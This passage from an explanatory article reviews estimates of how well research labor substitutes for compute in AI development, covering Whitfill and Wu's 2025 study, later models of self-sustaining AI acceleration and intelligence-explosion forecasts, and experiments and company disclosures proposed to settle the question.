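The instrument also does little about the most basic problem, that almost everything in the data changed steadily in one direction. All four companies faced roughly the same falling chip prices, so the regressions mostly compare later years with earlier ones. During those years, investors also put in far more money, and larger models kept performing better. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the growth of training compute explains much of the variation. With only 27 firm-years, it is hard to tell whether companies used more compute per employee because it was cheap or because they had found that scale worked. If scale was the reason, 2.58 greatly overstates how well labor and compute replace each other.

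### Which estimate did Whitfill and Wu believe?

In the original forum post, Whitfill and Wu said they would pick the frontier-experiments version if they had to choose. They concluded that compute could be a major bottleneck for an intelligence explosion, but they did not change their minds much because the data were patchy and involved a lot of guesswork.

They preferred that version because, if the raw-compute version were correct, controlling for training compute should not change the estimate, but it lowers it from 2.58 to −0.10. They conceded in a footnote that this reasoning was far from airtight, since an extra control can make the estimate worse if both versions are wrong. The one-third assumption weakens the reasoning further, because it means that controlling for training compute also controls for the research compute that the regression is meant to explain. With noisy data, that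 would distort the estimate even if the raw-compute version were right.

In the paper, Whitfill and Wu repeat the argument but no longer express a preference. They weigh it against the better data behind the raw-compute version and write that it is "not obvious which specification is correct". They conclude that compute may remain a bottleneck if progress depends on experiments at the frontier, and is less of one if researchers can learn enough from smaller runs. Whitfill has since become more openly critical of the evidence on all sides. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill describe the data and assumptions behind the debate as "shakier than most people realize".

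## How have the estimates been used, and what has Wu worked on since?

Wu and Whitfill later looked for quantities that AI companies could measure directly, instead of inferring σ from prices. In July 2026 they published a paper on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Their co-authors were Tom Cunningham of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and six other economists. The group studied "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up without growth in chips, staff or other outside inputs. This is a weaker condition than an explosion in which progress becomes infinite at a finite date.

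Their central loop runs from algorithms to model capabilities and back. Better algorithms make models more capable, and more capable models help find better algorithms. Each link has a strength, which is the percentage change in its output when its input rises by 1%. The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths multiply to more than 1:

r × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to algorithms) > 1

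The returns to research effort, r, equal λ/(1−φ) in the notation of the 2025 study. When research effort and algorithm quality both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of algorithm quality divided by the growth rate of research effort.

This condition doesn't contain σ. Whitfill and Wu had to assume a CES function to predict what would happen once labor had multiplied a thousandfold. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that anyone knows the right function, because nobody understands well how AI researchers differ from human ones. They argue that it may be possible to measure the loop's current strength without knowing the function. But that strength can change. If labor and experiments are complements, more capable models add less and less to research as experiments run short, and an acceleration that has already begun can fizzle out. Wu and her co-authors therefore cannot say how long an acceleration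 would last. They still find it unclear whether companies need more experimental compute as their training runs grow, the point on which the two versions of the 2025 model differed.

They describe another way fixed hardware could stop progress, even if experiments were plentiful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that much past algorithmic progress came from improvements that help mainly in very large training runs. If training runs stopped growing, such improvements might run out. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because those were the ones they needed, and a company with fixed hardware might look for different ones.

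### How close is the threshold?

Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate how strong the loop is now. They set r at 1 because algorithm quality and research inputs have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Tripling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 7 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

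The actual figure so far is about 9% per point. In February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool Claude Code, the productivity gain from AI was not clearly above zero. In an Anthropic survey in spring 2026, engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between the release of Claude Code and Claude Opus 4.8, and a fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also expect the gain per point to be rising.

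Both numbers are uncertain. By one estimate they list, algorithms improve tenfold a year. That would raise r to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, so the measured 9% would be enough. But research effort also depends on compute, which Ho and Whitfill estimate accounts for about two thirds of research spending. In the Cobb-Douglas case, making staff four times as productive would then raise research effort by only about 60%, or 3% per point.

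Wu's work on coding tests adds another reason for caution. Because maintainers in the METR (2026) study would have rejected about half of the code that passed its test, an index built from benchmark scores may rise faster than the models' usefulness. But the AI systems had no chance to revise their code after feedback, so the result does not show that they were incapable of acceptable work.

Cunningham and colleagues also cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found savings cheaply at first, but progress nearly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. The returns to spending on human labor fell much more slowly. The agents' costs included chips for experiments, so they seem to have run out of ideas rather than compute. This was one run on a small problem, but it suggests that abundant AI labor can stop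 being useful before experiments become scarce.

In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They list several possible bottlenecks, including experiments, and do not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They conclude that they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Returns to research with and without a compute bottleneck

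Ho and Whitfill had estimated r in 2025 for three fields of AI by comparing the growth of software efficiency in each field with the number of published papers, a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate was 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval of 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval of 0.73 to 2.09. Reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, had the widest interval, from 0.38 to 2.71.

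An r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if compute is not a bottleneck. As long as φ is below 1, the 2025 study's condition, φ + sλ > 1, is the same as s × r > 1, where s is again the response of research effort to labor. The relation between labor and compute therefore determines how large r must be:

| Labor and compute in research | Long-run value of s | r needed for an explosion |
|---|---|---|
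| Substitutes (σ above 1) | 1 | above 1 |
| Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), two-thirds weight on compute | 1/3 | above 3 |
| Complements (σ below 1) | 0 | no value is enough |

Ho and Whitfill apply the Cobb-Douglas correction in their appendix, and this brings all of their central estimates of r below 1. The estimate for language models drops from 1.89 to 0.63. A second method, based on OpenAI's growth since late 2022, gives an r of roughly 0.96 before the correction and 0.3 after it. Over that period, OpenAI's compute spending rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while algorithms improved about threefold.

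Ho and Whitfill distrust the data behind all these numbers. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that come from elsewhere. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a design feature inspired by work in computer vision. Counting only the staff and chips of AI companies leaves out academic research, and including it would raise r if it has grown more slowly than the companies. For output, they had only an average growth rate for each field, so they had to assume steady progress.

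They also doubt the growth equation itself. Economists developed it for whole economies, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it places no limit on how much research people can do in parallel. With enough researchers, it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes, although some experiments take weeks and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Like most such models, it represents AI progress as an increase in the number of researchers rather than in their intelligence. Smarter researchers might contribute far more than their numbers suggest, which would raise r. But intelligence may have grown more slowly than efficiency, so using it as the measure of output could lower r.

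### A warning to policymakers

The 2025 study has reached a wider audience through *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), in which Chan, Winter and colleagues urge governments to prepare for such an explosion. Their co-authors include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Davidson is also a co-author, as is Daniel Eth, with whom he wrote Forethought's earlier report on the software-only explosion.

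Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips alone could run between 2 million and 200 million automated researchers, if expert-level systems cost no more to run than today's. Leading companies employ thousands of human researchers, so this would increase research labor roughly a thousandfold or more. In the CES formula with equal weights, a thousandfold increase in labor speeds up research about 32 times if σ is 1, about 4.5 times if σ is 0.7, and not at all if σ is 0.

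They rely on Whitfill and Wu for evidence on whether compute would be a bottleneck. They write that the limited data suggest an intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier training runs grow. They consider it unclear whether experiments do need this. Small experiments may reveal little about the largest models, but researchers already extrapolate some results from very small runs, and more research could improve the extrapolation.

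Whitfill and Wu wrote only that compute may remain a bottleneck in this case, which is a weaker claim than "impossible." The answer also depends on what counts as an explosion, by which Chan and colleagues mean years of progress compressed into months or less. If σ were 0.7, as in manufacturing, labor and experiments would be complements, but research could still go up to five times as fast. At that top speed, for as long as it lasted, two years of progress would take about five months.

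In a note, they say that more efficient algorithms do not remove the bottleneck, which is the cancellation in the frontier-experiments version. A company could avoid the cancellation for a while by holding its frontier model's capability fixed. They do not mention this in the note, but their supplement lists better extrapolation and experiments that use less compute among the ways around a compute bottleneck.

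Their most striking calculation ignores compute. Using averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, they find that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. They acknowledge that this assumes no other bottlenecks. With the Cobb-Douglas correction, progress would slow down instead. The calculation also uses a λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Ho and Whitfill had called such values unrealistic, and Whitfill and Wu's model does not allow them. This problem matters much less than leaving out compute, because with a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speedup would still happen in just under two years.

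Chan and colleagues cite the 2026 paper Wu co-wrote to support their view that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are approaching it. According to Anthropic figures they quote, AI systems completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August.

### An explosion in 49% of simulations

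In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI tries to estimate the chances of an intelligence explosion. He divides AI research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. Greater capability lets AI systems take over more tasks, and greater efficiency lets a company run more AI labor on the same chips. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, because the remaining human tasks would hold up research if only efficiency improved, and a fixed supply of AI labor would have to cover more and more tasks if only capability did.

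He calculates a return for each, which must be above 1. Efficiency has grown slightly faster than the research staff of AI companies, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to software and estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. This gives a return of 3.45. When he draws all the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both returns are above 1 in 49% of draws.

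Tadepalli cites Whitfill and Wu for estimates that range from perfect complements to substitutes, but he needs a different elasticity. His σ measures how well AI systems' work can replace human work across tasks, whereas theirs measures how well labor can replace compute for experiments. He says no estimate of his σ exists, and takes 0.61 from GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI automation, with a range from 0 to 0.83. The 2025 study helps justify the lower end of that range. The choice of σ makes little difference to his result. Even with a σ of 0, the capability return would be about 1.35, and he finds that knowing σ exactly would remove only 2% of the uncertainty about an explosion, compared with 45% for knowing the rate of efficiency progress.

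Tadepalli acknowledges that his model leaves out compute for experiments. The 49% therefore holds only if experiments do not limit research, either because labor can replace them or because they get cheaper quickly enough. In the Cobb-Douglas case with a two-thirds weight on compute, an explosion would require both returns to be above 3. The efficiency return is below 2.52 in 97.5% of his draws, so an explosion would occur in fewer than one draw in forty. If experiments were complements to labor and in fixed supply, it would occur in none, because he assumes that ideas get harder to find. Leaving out experiments could change the result far more than any of the inputs he varies.

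Other omissions in Tadepalli's model have the opposite effect. The model never reaches full automation, and it represents AI systems with better research judgment than the best people only as a gain in efficiency on the relevant tasks. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges he chose to cover the published evidence.

He thanks Wu for feedback, as do Chan and colleagues. Chan and Wu are also at GovAI, so these papers come from a fairly small group of researchers. The papers have made the 2025 estimates better known, but they add no new data on whether labor can replace experiments.

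### Experiments and disclosures that could help

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and that experiments are now the best way to make progress. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Random budgets would avoid a basic problem with the 2025 data, in which compute, pay and model size all rose together for many possible reasons.

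They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. This would measure x, the factor in the frontier-experiments version that represents what researchers can learn from smaller runs. A third set of experiments would separate improvements in algorithms from improvements in training data. If most progress has come from better data, an explosion might be less likely, though AI systems could also help produce and filter data. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that a full test at the frontier would require enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organizations have.

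Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies for figures on how their research budgets divide between staff, data, experiments and running AI systems that do research, and on how spending on experiments has changed over time. The totals that Denain and Wu used cover only single periods, and it is not clear how much of the money paid for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on the cost of running AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report such figures, because current rules don't specify them.

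To measure how well labor can replace experiments, Cunningham and colleagues propose that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute. Since this would be expensive, companies could vary AI labor instead of human labor. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The survey could identify an extreme case but probably not much else. In the CES formula with equal weights, doubling the staff raises research effort by 38% if σ is 0.7, by 41% if it is 1, and by 47% if it is 2.58. Few managers could guess accurately enough to tell these apart. If σ is 0, as in the frontier-experiments version, doubling the staff adds nothing, and managers would probably notice that. Asking about a hundredfold increase would separate the cases much better, since the speedups would be about 4, 10 and 35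 times. But no manager has run a team that grew a hundredfold on the same chips, so companies would have to try it with AI labor.
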